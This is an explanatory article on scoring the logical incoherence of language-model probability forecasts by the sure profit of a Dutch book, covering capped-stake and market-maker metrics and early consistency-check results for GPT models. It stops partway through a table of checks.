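# Measuring logical incoherence in language-model forecasts by the sure profit a bettor could make

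## What does it mean to make a sure profit from someone's probabilities?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side will lose money however events turn out. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti used the idea to explain why a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Researchers now apply it to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People increasingly ask these systems for the probability of natural disasters, economic outcomes and major events in their own lives. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that people may assume the answers all come from one coherent picture of the world. The answers often conflict. For example, a model may give 60% to an event and, when asked separately, 60% to its opposite. A bettor who could trade at those figures would profit whatever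 happened, and the size of the profit can measure how badly the answers conflict.

A forecaster whose probabilities allow no sure profit may still be bad, since its answers can be consistent with each other and all be wrong. The main open question about the measure is how much it reveals about a model's reasoning, beyond consistency on the particular questions chosen.

### Two forecasts of 60%

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the example of a model that gives the Democratic and Republican parties each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. If we assume for simplicity that one of the two must win, the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

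We can express the conflict in money by treating each probability as the price of a bet. A bet with a stake of one unit pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who puts the chance at 60% should regard 0.60 as a fair price, because that is the bet's average payout by their own estimate. They should also be as willing to sell the bet at 0.60 as to buy it. The price scales with the stake, so a half-unit bet costs 0.30 and pays 0.50 if the event happens.

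Now let an imagined bettor, the arbitrageur, sell the forecaster a half-unit bet on each party.

| | Democrats win | Republicans win |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur takes in for the two bets | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Arbitrageur pays out on the Democratic bet | 0.50 | 0 |
| Arbitrageur pays out on the Republican bet | 0 | 0.50 |
| Arbitrageur's gain | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The arbitrageur gains 0.10 either way, and the forecaster loses the same amount. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, each bet in such a set has an expected value of zero by the forecaster's own probabilities, and the sure loss appears only when someone combines the bets. Combining them assumes, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains, that a forecaster who should pay 0.30 for each of two bets should pay 0.60 for the pair. A person might well refuse the second bet after buying the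 first, but someone who is only doing arithmetic on a list of a model's answers can treat the assumption as a rule of calculation.

If the model had assigned 40% to each party, the arbitrageur would buy instead of selling. Two half-unit bets would cost 0.40 and one would pay 0.50, for the same gain of 0.10. At 60% and 40%, neither buying nor selling makes a sure profit, because the two bets cost 0.50 and pay 0.50.

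A *possible world* is an assignment of true or false to every question that respects the logical relations between them. Two yes-or-no questions allow four assignments, but exactly one party must win, which rules out "both parties win" and "neither party wins" and leaves the two columns of the table. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each at the forecaster's own stated probabilities, that makes the forecaster lose in every possible world. A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution over the possible worlds could produce it. In the election example, the chance of a Democratic win determines the whole distribution, because the Republicans get the remainder. No distribution gives both parties 60%. Answers of 60% and 40% are coherent, and so are 99% and 1%.

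Coherence is a property of a set of answers, so it depends on which questions are asked. If the model had answered only the question about the Democrats, its 60% would have been coherent. The conflict appears with the second question. More generally, Andrews and Sarkar stress that adding events to a set can raise their measure of incoherence or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Coherent answers to a few questions are therefore weak evidence that the model's answers to other questions would be coherent.

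### De Finetti's theorem

The arithmetic above is an instance of a general result that goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). A finite set of stated probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it, meaning that no combination of bets at those probabilities guarantees a profit. An arbitrageur can therefore test whether the probabilities are coherent by searching every combination of bets for a sure profit.

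Coherent probabilities rule out a Dutch book. For example, the answers 60% and 40% come from a distribution that puts weight 0.6 on the world where the Democrats win and 0.4 on the world where the Republicans win. Each bet at those prices is fair under this distribution, so the forecaster's gains and losses, averaged across the two worlds with these weights, come to zero for any collection of bets. If the forecaster lost in every world, the average would be negative. So the forecaster must break even or gain in at least one world.

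*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* presents a geometrical argument, which it credits to de Finetti, for the reverse claim that incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book. The forecaster's two answers can be plotted as a point, with the Democrats' chance on the horizontal axis and the Republicans' chance on the vertical axis. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every coherent pair of answers is a mixture of these two points, and the mixtures fill the straight line between them. The answers (0.6, 0.6) lie off that line.

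The arbitrageur uses the gap between the point and the line to choose the bets. The nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5), and each stated probability is 0.1 too high, so the arbitrageur sells a bet with a stake of 0.1 on each party. The forecaster pays 0.12 for the two bets, collects 0.10 whoever wins, and loses 0.02. Multiplying the stakes by five gives the half-unit bets in the table. If one of the stated probabilities had been lower than its nearest coherent value, the arbitrageur would have bought that bet.

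The recipe works for any finite number of questions, with one dimension for each. The mixtures of possible worlds form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. If we draw a boundary through the nearest coherent point, at right angles to the gap, every possible world therefore lies on the boundary or on the side away from the forecaster's stated answers. Moving from the stated answers to any possible world then covers at least the full length of the gap in the gap's direction, so with stakes chosen by this recipe the forecaster's loss is at least the squared length of the gap. In the example, that is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

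This assumes the arbitrageur knows which worlds are possible. That is easy when two parties compete and exactly one wins. But the logical relations between some claims would take a very long computation to uncover, so a reasoner with limited computation may be unable to work them out.

### What a language model's forecast consists of

A language model's forecast consists of a question, a prompt that asks it, and the number the model returns. The question must be precise enough to settle later. In the format that Paleka and colleagues use, each question has a title, a body with detailed resolution criteria, and a resolution date. One of their examples, from the forecasting website Metaculus, asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. The body requires at least one person to survive the landing and carry out an activity outside the spacecraft on the Martian surface, with public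 documentation, and a space agency such as NASA or ESA settles any disputes. The title says "before 2030", but the body allows a landing up to December 31, 2030, so a forecaster who read only the title would be answering a slightly different question.

Andrews and Sarkar use events with simpler definitions. They tell the model that it is a probabilistic forecaster and show it a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, scaled by how much the returns typically vary. They then ask for the probability that a future day's return will fall in a given range. The model must reply with a single number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. If the reply is missing or malformed, they send the query again.

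*Elicitation* is the way a researcher obtains a probability from a model, including the prompt, the answer format, and whether several questions share a session. Both teams normally ask each question separately. In the basic set-up of Andrews and Sarkar, each query goes to its own session, with no access to the other queries or their answers. They chose this to mimic ordinary use, in which different people ask a model different questions in sessions that share no context. A model that gives the Republicans 60% in one session therefore has no record of having given the Democrats 60% in another. Its answers will be compatible only if something the sessions share, such as the model's training or the data in the prompt, makes them so.

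Coherence in this sense is a property of the model's responses. Andrews and Sarkar note that these may or may not correspond to anything one could call the model's true beliefs.

### Accuracy, calibration and the wait for outcomes

People usually judge forecasters by how close their probabilities come to what happens. The standard measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026, following Brier, 1950). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, so the model that gave both parties 60% would average 0.26 whichever party won. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, and *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a study of training models to forecast, assigns that score whenever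 a model declines to answer.

A low Brier score can also come from easy questions. If the events in a test happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 5% every time will average 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares each model with a reference forecast based on how often events in the same group occurred.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should happen. To measure calibration, *Do Your Own Research* sorts a model's forecasts by stated probability into ten groups of equal size and compares the probabilities in each group with the share of events that occurred. A forecaster who always says 5% is well calibrated on this test if about 5% of the events happen, but the forecasts are useless for telling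 one event from another.

By these outcome-based standards, AI forecasting has become very good. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a Metaculus tournament, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

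However, both the Brier score and calibration need outcomes, and many of the forecasts that matter most to decisions will not have outcomes for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about stock returns two, five and ten years after dates in late 2025. Nobody can compute a Brier score for the ten-year answers until 2035, long after the model has gone out of use.

Researchers can instead test a model on past questions with known answers, but the model may have seen those answers in its training data, whose contents developers do not always disclose. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that many forms of such leakage make test results hard to trust. Some kinds of question also have no useful past examples to test on. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues give the example of questions about pandemics before 2020.

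Coherence can be tested before the outcomes are known, because an arbitrageur needs only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the questions. However, the test can't detect answers that are consistent but wrong. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Checking whether coherent models nonetheless tend to be more accurate requires data on outcomes.

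The profit is hypothetical. Andrews and Sarkar point out that no one can buy or sell at their models' predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about people, explaining that a "sure loss" means a loss if the parties actually place and settle the bets. Someone with incoherent beliefs can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. If the bookmaker took the wrong side of each bet by mistake, the incoherent person would even make a sure gain. The profit can still measure how far a set of answers lies from any coherent set. But the 0.10 in the election example can't yet serve as that measure, because it depends on the half-unit stakes as much as on the answers. With stakes of five units on each party, the same two forecasts would yield a profit of 1.00, so a score needs a rule that keeps the arbitrageur from raising it by betting more.

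## How is the sure profit turned into a score?

Paleka and colleagues point out that at fixed prices, an arbitrageur can repeat a winning combination of bets without limit, so any incoherent answers offer an unlimited profit. Probabilities of 50% and 51% for an event and its negation would offer the same unlimited profit as 90% and 90%. To get a useful score, researchers either cap the arbitrageur's stakes or let the prices move as the arbitrageur trades.

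### Capping the stakes

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, proposed dividing the sure loss by the money that either side puts up. The buyer of a one-unit bet at 0.60 puts in 0.60 and the seller adds 0.40, so the winner collects the full unit. In the election example, the forecaster buys two half-unit bets and puts in 0.60, while the arbitrageur puts in 0.40. The sure gain of 0.10 is one sixth of the forecaster's money and one quarter of the arbitrageur's. The paper calls the highest possible fraction of the forecaster's money the rate of loss, and the highest possible fraction of the arbitrageur's the rate of profit. Neither rate changes when all the stakes are multiplied by the same number.

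Andrews and Sarkar divide the sure profit by the sum of both sides' contributions, which always equals the stake. The *capped-stake profit* is the largest sure profit when the bets' total stake is at most one unit. In the election example it is exactly 0.10, because two half-unit bets reach the one-unit limit and no other split gives a larger sure profit.

The choice of divisor can change which answers look worse. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), by the same three statisticians, considers three events of which exactly one must happen. If the forecaster gives each event 0.5, the arbitrageur's best rate of profit is 1/3, from selling equal bets on all three. If the forecaster gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the arbitrageur does better by selling one-unit bets on only the first two. These take in 1.30, pay out at most 1.00, and require 0.70 of the arbitrageur's own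 money, for a rate of 3/7. The capped-stake profit is 0.167 for both sets of answers, because in each case the arbitrageur sells a one-third-unit bet on every event, takes in 0.50 and pays out 0.33.

To write the score down in general, let p₁, …, pₙ be the stated probabilities and b₁, …, bₙ the stakes. A positive stake means that the arbitrageur buys the bet and a negative stake means that the arbitrageur sells it. In a given possible world, let wᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not. Bet i costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢwᵢ, so the arbitrageur's total gain in that world is

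b₁(w₁ − p₁) + b₂(w₂ − p₂) + … + bₙ(wₙ − pₙ).

The capped-stake profit is the largest gain that the arbitrageur can guarantee in every world while keeping |b₁| + … + |bₙ| at or below 1. A linear program finds it by maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The program maximises a number t, with one constraint per world requiring the bets to gain at least t there and another imposing the cap. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes the same program as a penalty for training models. He notes that a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of events and worlds, although the number of worlds can be very large.

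Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the score with a model's answers about a stock's next daily return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last range combines the first two, so its probability should have been their sum, 0.7833.

The arbitrageur buys a one-third-unit bet on each narrow range, paying 0.2611 in total, and sells a one-third-unit bet on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the arbitrageur collects a third of a unit on that bet and pays out a third on the wide one. If it lands outside both, no bet pays. In every case the arbitrageur keeps the difference of about 0.011.

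The model had answered fourteen questions about this return, and the best set of bets used only these three. This case was chosen because it was unusually incoherent.

### The profit as a distance

The capped-stake profit also measures how far the answers would have to move to become coherent. It equals the smallest number d for which someone could make all the answers coherent without changing any of them by more than d. In the stock example, the model's answers for the narrow ranges are too low for its answer on the wide one, by 0.0334 in total. The smallest correction spreads this gap evenly over the three answers, moving each by 0.0111. The narrow ranges rise to 0.4111 and 0.3944, and the wide range falls to 0.8056. (The last digits differ slightly because of rounding.)

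We prove the equality in two steps. First, suppose there are coherent answers q₁, …, qₙ such that each qᵢ differs from the stated answer pᵢ by at most d. Some probability distribution over the worlds produces them. Under that distribution, the arbitrageur's average gain is b₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(qₙ − pₙ). Each bracket is at most d in size and the stakes add up to at most 1, so the average is at most d. The gain in the worst world can't be higher than the average, so the arbitrageur can't guarantee more than d.

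The remaining step is to show that the arbitrageur can reach the smallest such d. Andrews and Sarkar give a proof, and Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a very short version. The proof uses a game in which the arbitrageur chooses the bets and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the worlds to keep the arbitrageur's average gain low. When the arbitrageur moves first, the opponent can do no better than put all the probability on the world that is worst for the arbitrageur, so the value of the game is the capped-stake profit.

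Because the gain is linear in each player's choice, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, a minimax theorem guarantees that the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. We can therefore assume the opponent moves first and chooses a distribution that produces the answers q₁, …, qₙ. The arbitrageur's best reply is to stake the whole unit on the question where qᵢ and pᵢ differ most, which gains that difference. The opponent will choose the distribution that makes this largest difference as small as possible, so the value of the game is that smallest possible value, d.

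This result bounds the effect of rounding. Andrews and Sarkar ask for answers to four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005. If the unrounded answers were coherent, a bettor can't make a sure profit above 0.00005 from the rounded ones.

Dragonevskiy does not claim that the equality is new. He traces the idea of dividing the sure loss by the size of the bets to papers by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane from 2002 and 2003. He credits the link between sure losses and distances partly to De Bona and Finger's *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (2015).

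The distance that the profit measures depends on how the bets are capped. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the questions weights that add up to one and limits each bet separately. The arbitrageur can then bet the maximum on every answer that needs adjusting, rather than choosing where to spend a single allowance. The profit equals the weighted average of the adjustments needed to make the answers coherent, instead of the largest adjustment.

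Suppose a model gives both parties 60% in one two-party election and both parties 50% in another. The total-stake cap gives a score of 0.10, the same as for the first election alone. Kato's cap with equal weights gives 0.05, because half the answers need no adjustment. If the model had given both parties 60% in the second election too, both caps would give 0.10. The total-stake cap therefore gives the same score to a set of answers with one contradiction as to a set full of equally bad ones.

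*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) limits the forecaster's liability and considers bets made over time. If the forecaster's present valuation of a payoff differs from the valuation it should expect to hold after updating on new evidence, a bettor can offer a sequence of contracts that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. The sure loss is at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's initial wealth, where D is the total variation distance between the two predictive distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A distance of 0.20 allows a sure loss of up to one sixth of that wealth.

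### Betting against a market maker

A bookmaker who kept losing to the same customer would change the prices. Paleka and colleagues account for this in their score by treating the model's answers as the opening prices of a *logarithmic market maker*. This automated trader, based on work by the economist Robin Hanson, raises the price of a bet as people buy it and lowers the price as they sell.

A trader who moves the price of a bet from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not, where log is the natural logarithm. For example, moving the price from 0.40 to 0.50 earns 0.22 if the event happens and loses 0.18 if it does not. The trader would get the same result by buying about 0.41 units of the bet at an average price of 0.45.

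The *market-maker profit*, which Paleka and colleagues call the "arbitrage metric", is the largest profit the arbitrageur can guarantee, however the questions resolve, by moving the prices of the related questions. Each trade moves the prices towards coherent values, until no sure profit remains. The total is therefore limited unless the answers include flat contradictions, such as 0% and 100% for the same event.

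We can see this when a model gives different probabilities to two wordings of the same question. Say it gives a to one wording and b to the other, and the arbitrageur moves both prices to p. The total profit is

- log(p² / ab) if the event happens,
- log((1 − p)² / ((1 − a)(1 − b))) if it does not.

As p rises, the profit if the event happens goes up and the profit if it does not goes down. The guaranteed profit is therefore highest where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

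p / (1 − p) = √(ab / ((1 − a)(1 − b))),

so the new odds are the geometric mean of the odds implied by the two answers. Substituting this price back into either expression gives

market-maker profit = −2 log(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

Paleka and colleagues consider forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 for the same event. Any common price between 0.529 and 0.576 guarantees the arbitrageur some profit. The best price is 0.555, which guarantees a profit of 0.095.

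The arbitrageur buys about 0.63 units on the wording priced at 0.4, which raises its price to 0.555, and pays 0.299 in total. The arbitrageur also sells 0.63 units on the wording priced at 0.7, which lowers its price to 0.555, and receives 0.394. Both bets pay out in the same outcomes, so the payouts cancel and the arbitrageur keeps 0.095. At fixed prices, the arbitrageur would have made 0.30 on every unit and had no reason to stop trading.

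With more than two wordings, the arbitrageur averages the log-odds of the answers and moves every price to the probability whose log-odds equals that average. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)).

A question and its negation reduce to the same problem. If a model gives b to "the event will not happen", it has implied a probability of 1 − b for the event. Replacing b with 1 − b in the formula for two wordings gives

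market-maker profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For the election example, where a and b are both 0.6, this is 0.041.

### Conditional questions and the remaining checks

A conditional question such as "If it rains tomorrow, will the train be late?" has no answer if it stays dry. De Finetti treated a bet on such a question as cancelled, with all money returned, when the condition is false. Paleka and colleagues do the same, so the arbitrageur neither gains nor loses on the question in that case.

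Suppose a model gives a to rain, b to a late train if it rains, and c to rain and a late train together. Coherence requires that a × b = c. There are three possible worlds: rain and a late train, rain and a punctual train, and no rain. The arbitrageur chooses new prices that make the profit equal in all three, and the profit comes out as

−2 log(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c))).

This is the formula for two wordings of one question, with the product ab as one answer and c as the other, because the model has in effect given two probabilities for rain and a late train together. If it answers 0.5 for rain, 0.6 for a late train given rain, and 0.4 for both, the product is 0.3 and the profit is about 0.011. The arbitrageur raises the price of rain to 0.535 and the conditional price to 0.652, and lowers the joint price to 0.348, so that the new prices satisfy the multiplication rule.

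Paleka and colleagues use ten kinds of logical relation between questions. For most of them, the algebra is too messy to do by hand, so their program starts at the model's answers and moves the prices gradually, keeping the arbitrageur's profit growing at the same rate in every possible world.

The program finds the right adjustment by solving a set of linear equations, one for each world. Each equation's coefficients are the rates at which the profit in that world changes with each price. For a price p, the coefficient is 1/p if the event happens, −1/(1 − p) if it does not, and 0 if the bet is off. The process ends when the determinant of the coefficients reaches zero, because the equations then no longer have a unique solution. For the two wordings priced at 0.7 and 0.4, this happens exactly when the two prices meet.

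### Where the two scores disagree

For an event and its negation, the capped-stake profit is half the difference between the sum of the two answers and 100%. The market-maker profit also depends on how close the answers are to 0% or 100%.

| Answers to an event and its negation | Total | Capped-stake profit | Market-maker profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
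| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

Each pair below gives the probability that an event will happen, then the probability that it won't. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a total of 100% by ten points, so the capped-stake profit is 0.05 for each. The market-maker profit is more than five times as large for (0.89, 0.01). In that pair, the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, while the second puts it at 1%, so someone buying insurance against the event's failure would get very different advice from the two answers. In (0.50, 0.60), the corresponding figures are 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues consider it counter-intuitive, for many applications, to score the two pairs the same.

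The capped-stake profit is easy to interpret. A score of 0.05 means that at least one answer has to move by five percentage points or more for the answers to be coherent. However, the score doesn't account for the fact that a five-point error matters more for some questions than for others.

The market-maker profit also shrinks faster than the capped-stake profit as the discrepancy gets smaller. When the discrepancy falls from ten points to one, as in the table's first two rows, the capped-stake profit falls by a factor of ten and the market-maker profit by a factor of about a hundred. An average of market-maker profits over many questions will therefore depend mostly on the few with the largest discrepancies.

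The minimax argument, applied to the market maker, helps explain the difference. It shows that for unconditional questions the sure profit equals the smallest total *relative entropy* between a coherent set of answers and the stated ones. The relative entropy between a coherent answer q and a stated answer p is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It grows roughly with the square of the gap between them, and the same gap increases it more when the answers are near 0 or 1. Both scores are distances from the stated answers to the nearest coherent ones, but they define distance differently.

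As a result, the scores can rank the same answers in opposite orders. The pair (0.60, 0.60) is worse than (0.89, 0.01) by the capped-stake profit but better by the market-maker profit. If one model's errors tended to be near 50% and another's near 0 and 100%, the choice of score could decide which model was rated more coherent.

### Noise and thresholds

Language models often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Paleka and colleagues argue that an election model giving a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in another is no reason to discard it. They prefer scores that grow smoothly with the size of the inconsistency, as both profit measures do.

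To report how often a model fails, they count a check as failed if the market-maker profit is 0.01 or more. They chose this cutoff to match a forecaster whose probabilities for two competing parties add up to 110%. The pair (0.50, 0.60), for example, has a profit of 0.0102 and just fails. A smaller discrepancy is enough to fail when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. A model that gives 2% to an event and 94% to its negation is only four points short of 100%, but its profit is 0.011, so it also fails.

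Paleka and colleagues compute a second score, the *frequentist metric*, which compares the inconsistency with the noise that a reasonable forecaster might produce. They imagine a forecaster who runs a good simulator of the world many times for each question and reports the share of runs in which the event happened. Even if the simulator is perfectly consistent, the shares vary by chance.

For example, suppose that an event's true probability is 50%. The forecaster estimates it from 400 simulations, and estimates the probability of the event's negation from another 400. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the two estimates will seldom add up to exactly 100%.

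The metric is based on the number of standard deviations by which the answers miss the logical condition, rescaled so that it does not depend on the number of runs. For an event and its negation, with answers a and b, it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The true probabilities are unknown, so the formula uses the model's own answers to estimate the noise. The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a model answers exactly 0 or 1. The formula for other relations is derived in the same way, from how errors in the individual answers would combine. In the example of the rain and the train, the score would compare the gap between 0.3 and 0.4 with the noise in all three answers, which gives 0.16.

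When the condition is an inequality, a model passes automatically if its forecasts satisfy it. For example, if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely as the first.

A check fails when the metric exceeds 0.129. This threshold comes from assuming 400 simulations per question and a 99% confidence level, so the imagined forecaster would fail only about one time in a hundred. These settings were chosen to agree roughly with the market-maker threshold on simple cases. The pair (0.50, 0.59) scores 0.128 and passes, while (0.50, 0.60) scores 0.143 and fails. In the table's last two rows, (0.89, 0.01) is worse than (0.60, 0.60) by both the metric and the market-maker profit, but the metric scores are much closer together, at 0.30 and 0.29.

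The 400 runs are an assumption about how much noise to allow. The paper notes that they are not an estimate of how noisy any particular model is. A model that gave exactly 0.50 and 0.59 every time would pass, although its inconsistency would have nothing to do with noise. Measuring how much of a model's incoherence comes from noise requires asking it the same questions repeatedly.

When a model answers the same questions several times, its score can depend on whether we average the answers before computing the profit or compute a profit for each run and average those. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to both an event and its negation in one run, and 0.4 to both in another. Each run has a capped-stake profit of 0.10, but the averaged answers are 0.5 and 0.5, which give zero profit. Andrews and Sarkar point out that averaging the answers first can never give a higher capped-stake profit than averaging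 the profits, because the profit is a convex function of the answers. In most of their tests they average the profits, so noise within a run counts as incoherence.

### Adding questions

The capped-stake profit never falls when a researcher adds questions, because the arbitrageur can keep the old bets, ignore the new questions and still be guaranteed the same profit. The distance from the stated answers to the nearest coherent set can't shrink either, because that set has more answers to fit. A model tested on 14 questions will therefore tend to look more coherent than the same model tested on 100, and a comparison between models is fair only if they answer the same questions.

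New questions affect the sure profit when they connect previously unrelated answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about two stocks and found that, when no question linked the stocks, the profit from both sets of answers together equalled the larger of the two separate profits. This follows from the cap on total stakes, since the bettor does best by staking the full amount on the set with the larger profit.

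With the market maker, each question has its own price and there is no shared limit on stakes, so an arbitrageur can fully exploit two separate sets of incoherent forecasts and add up the profits. If a model gives both parties 60% in each of two unrelated elections, the capped-stake profit is 0.10, the same as for one election, but the market-maker profit doubles from 0.041 to 0.082. Paleka and colleagues add up the profits from different checks in this way. The total grows with the number of checks, so comparing tests of different lengths requires an average.

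The score also depends on how many questions the arbitrageur may combine. Dragonevskiy considers arbitrageurs who can bet on at most two related questions at once, then at most three, and so on, and shows that the profit never falls as the limit increases. In the stock example, an arbitrageur restricted to two of the three answers cannot make a sure profit, because the answers of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the narrow ranges are compatible with each other, and each is compatible with 0.8167 for the wide range. The arbitrageur must bet on all three to make the sure profit of 0.011.

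Paleka and colleagues compute the profit separately for each small group of related questions, so they can miss a conflict that appears only across groups. Andrews and Sarkar apply the linear program to the whole set of questions at once. Andrews notes that if this finds no sure profit, the model's answers satisfy every condition that the laws of probability impose on them.

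## How are related questions built, and what did the first tests find?

Both profit measures assume that the tester knows exactly how the questions are logically related. A mistake in wording the questions can make coherent answers appear to allow a sure profit.

### Judging answers that no one can verify

The method grew out of a concern that if AI systems become better than people at a task, people will struggle to tell whether any single answer is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing whether the answers are consistent with each other instead. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of passing the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the test can't show which.

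A *consistency check* is a type of logical relation between questions, together with the condition that coherent probabilities must meet on it.

Fluri and colleagues first tried the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or reflecting the board can't affect who wins. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of the positions. A system can therefore be much stronger than people at a task and still give inconsistent answers.

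Their forecasting test used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. It covered four checks with 380 questions in 1,220 variants. The last two columns show how often each model's answers exceeded the cutoff for a "strong" violation.

| Check | Questions | Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
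| Paraphrase | 104 | Four wordings of a question get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | Forecasts of a record or running total for later years never move backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of B, times the chance of A given B | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, word for word, about 6% of the sets exceeded the cutoff, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

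In many of its worst failures on negation, GPT-3.5-turbo either overlooked the word "not" or reasoned correctly about the negated question but then reported the probability of the original event. GPT-4 did not make these errors on these questions.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent through prompting. They told GPT-4 to first write out the opposite question and make sure the two answers were consistent. Its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The last change is only five of the 51 question sets, so it may be noise. Still, there was no sign that prompting GPT-4 to respect one logical relation helped it with the others.

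Each of the four checks had its own ad hoc formula, scaled from 0 to 1, and all shared a cutoff of 0.2. The negation score is the distance between the sum of the pair's probabilities and 100%, so a pair counted as a violation only if its sum was off by more than 20 points. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between two products that should be equal, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the cutoff. GPT-4's violation rates of 10.9% for negation and 58.8% for Bayes' rule therefore don't show that it was five times worse at conditional probabilities than at negation.

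The monotonicity score depends only on the order of the five forecasts. If a model puts the forecasts for two neighbouring years in the wrong order, the score is 0.05, however far apart those forecasts are. Paleka and colleagues introduced the market-maker profit partly to give all the checks a common unit.

### From single questions to related groups

Paleka and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write most of the related questions. The new forecasting questions have detailed resolution criteria, while those from 2023 were single sentences.

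The team first collected more than 500 base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all settled between May 1 and August 15, 2024. GPT-4o then checked each question for clear criteria and for agreement between title and body, and 242 passed.

Other base questions came from news articles published in July and August 2024. Articles mostly report things that happened, so questions taken straight from them would nearly all have the answer "yes". To correct for this, the team had GPT-4o write variants that changed one or two details. For example, a question about Tesla upgrading the software of 1.5 million vehicles in China became one about Ford in the United States. This turned 221 questions into 4,763. They used a model with internet access to look up the outcomes, discarded the questions it couldn't settle, and kept 2,621 for building related groups. They used 1,000 of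 these to measure the models' accuracy.

Some checks combine two or more base questions, and random combinations can be absurd. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. They had a language model rate 2,000 combinations from 0 to 10 for how likely anyone would be to care about the questions together, and kept the highest-rated ones.

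GPT-4o then wrote a title and resolution criteria for each new question, while ordinary code worked out the dates. For example, one pair of base questions asked whether the United States would pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028 and whether Canada would adopt a nationwide AI policy by the same date. The new question asked whether both would happen.

The researchers used a further GPT-4o query to reject groups whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. Joining the two original questions with "and" would have made the relation certain, but they decided against it because the unnatural format might change how models answer.

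Each model answered every question in a separate query. The team tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models, most of them on 500 groups of questions for each check.

### The ten checks

The examples in this table all use the same beliefs about tomorrow's weather and a train. There is a 50% chance of rain. The train has a 60% chance of being late if it rains and 20% if it stays dry.

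| Check | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Late 40%, not late 60% |
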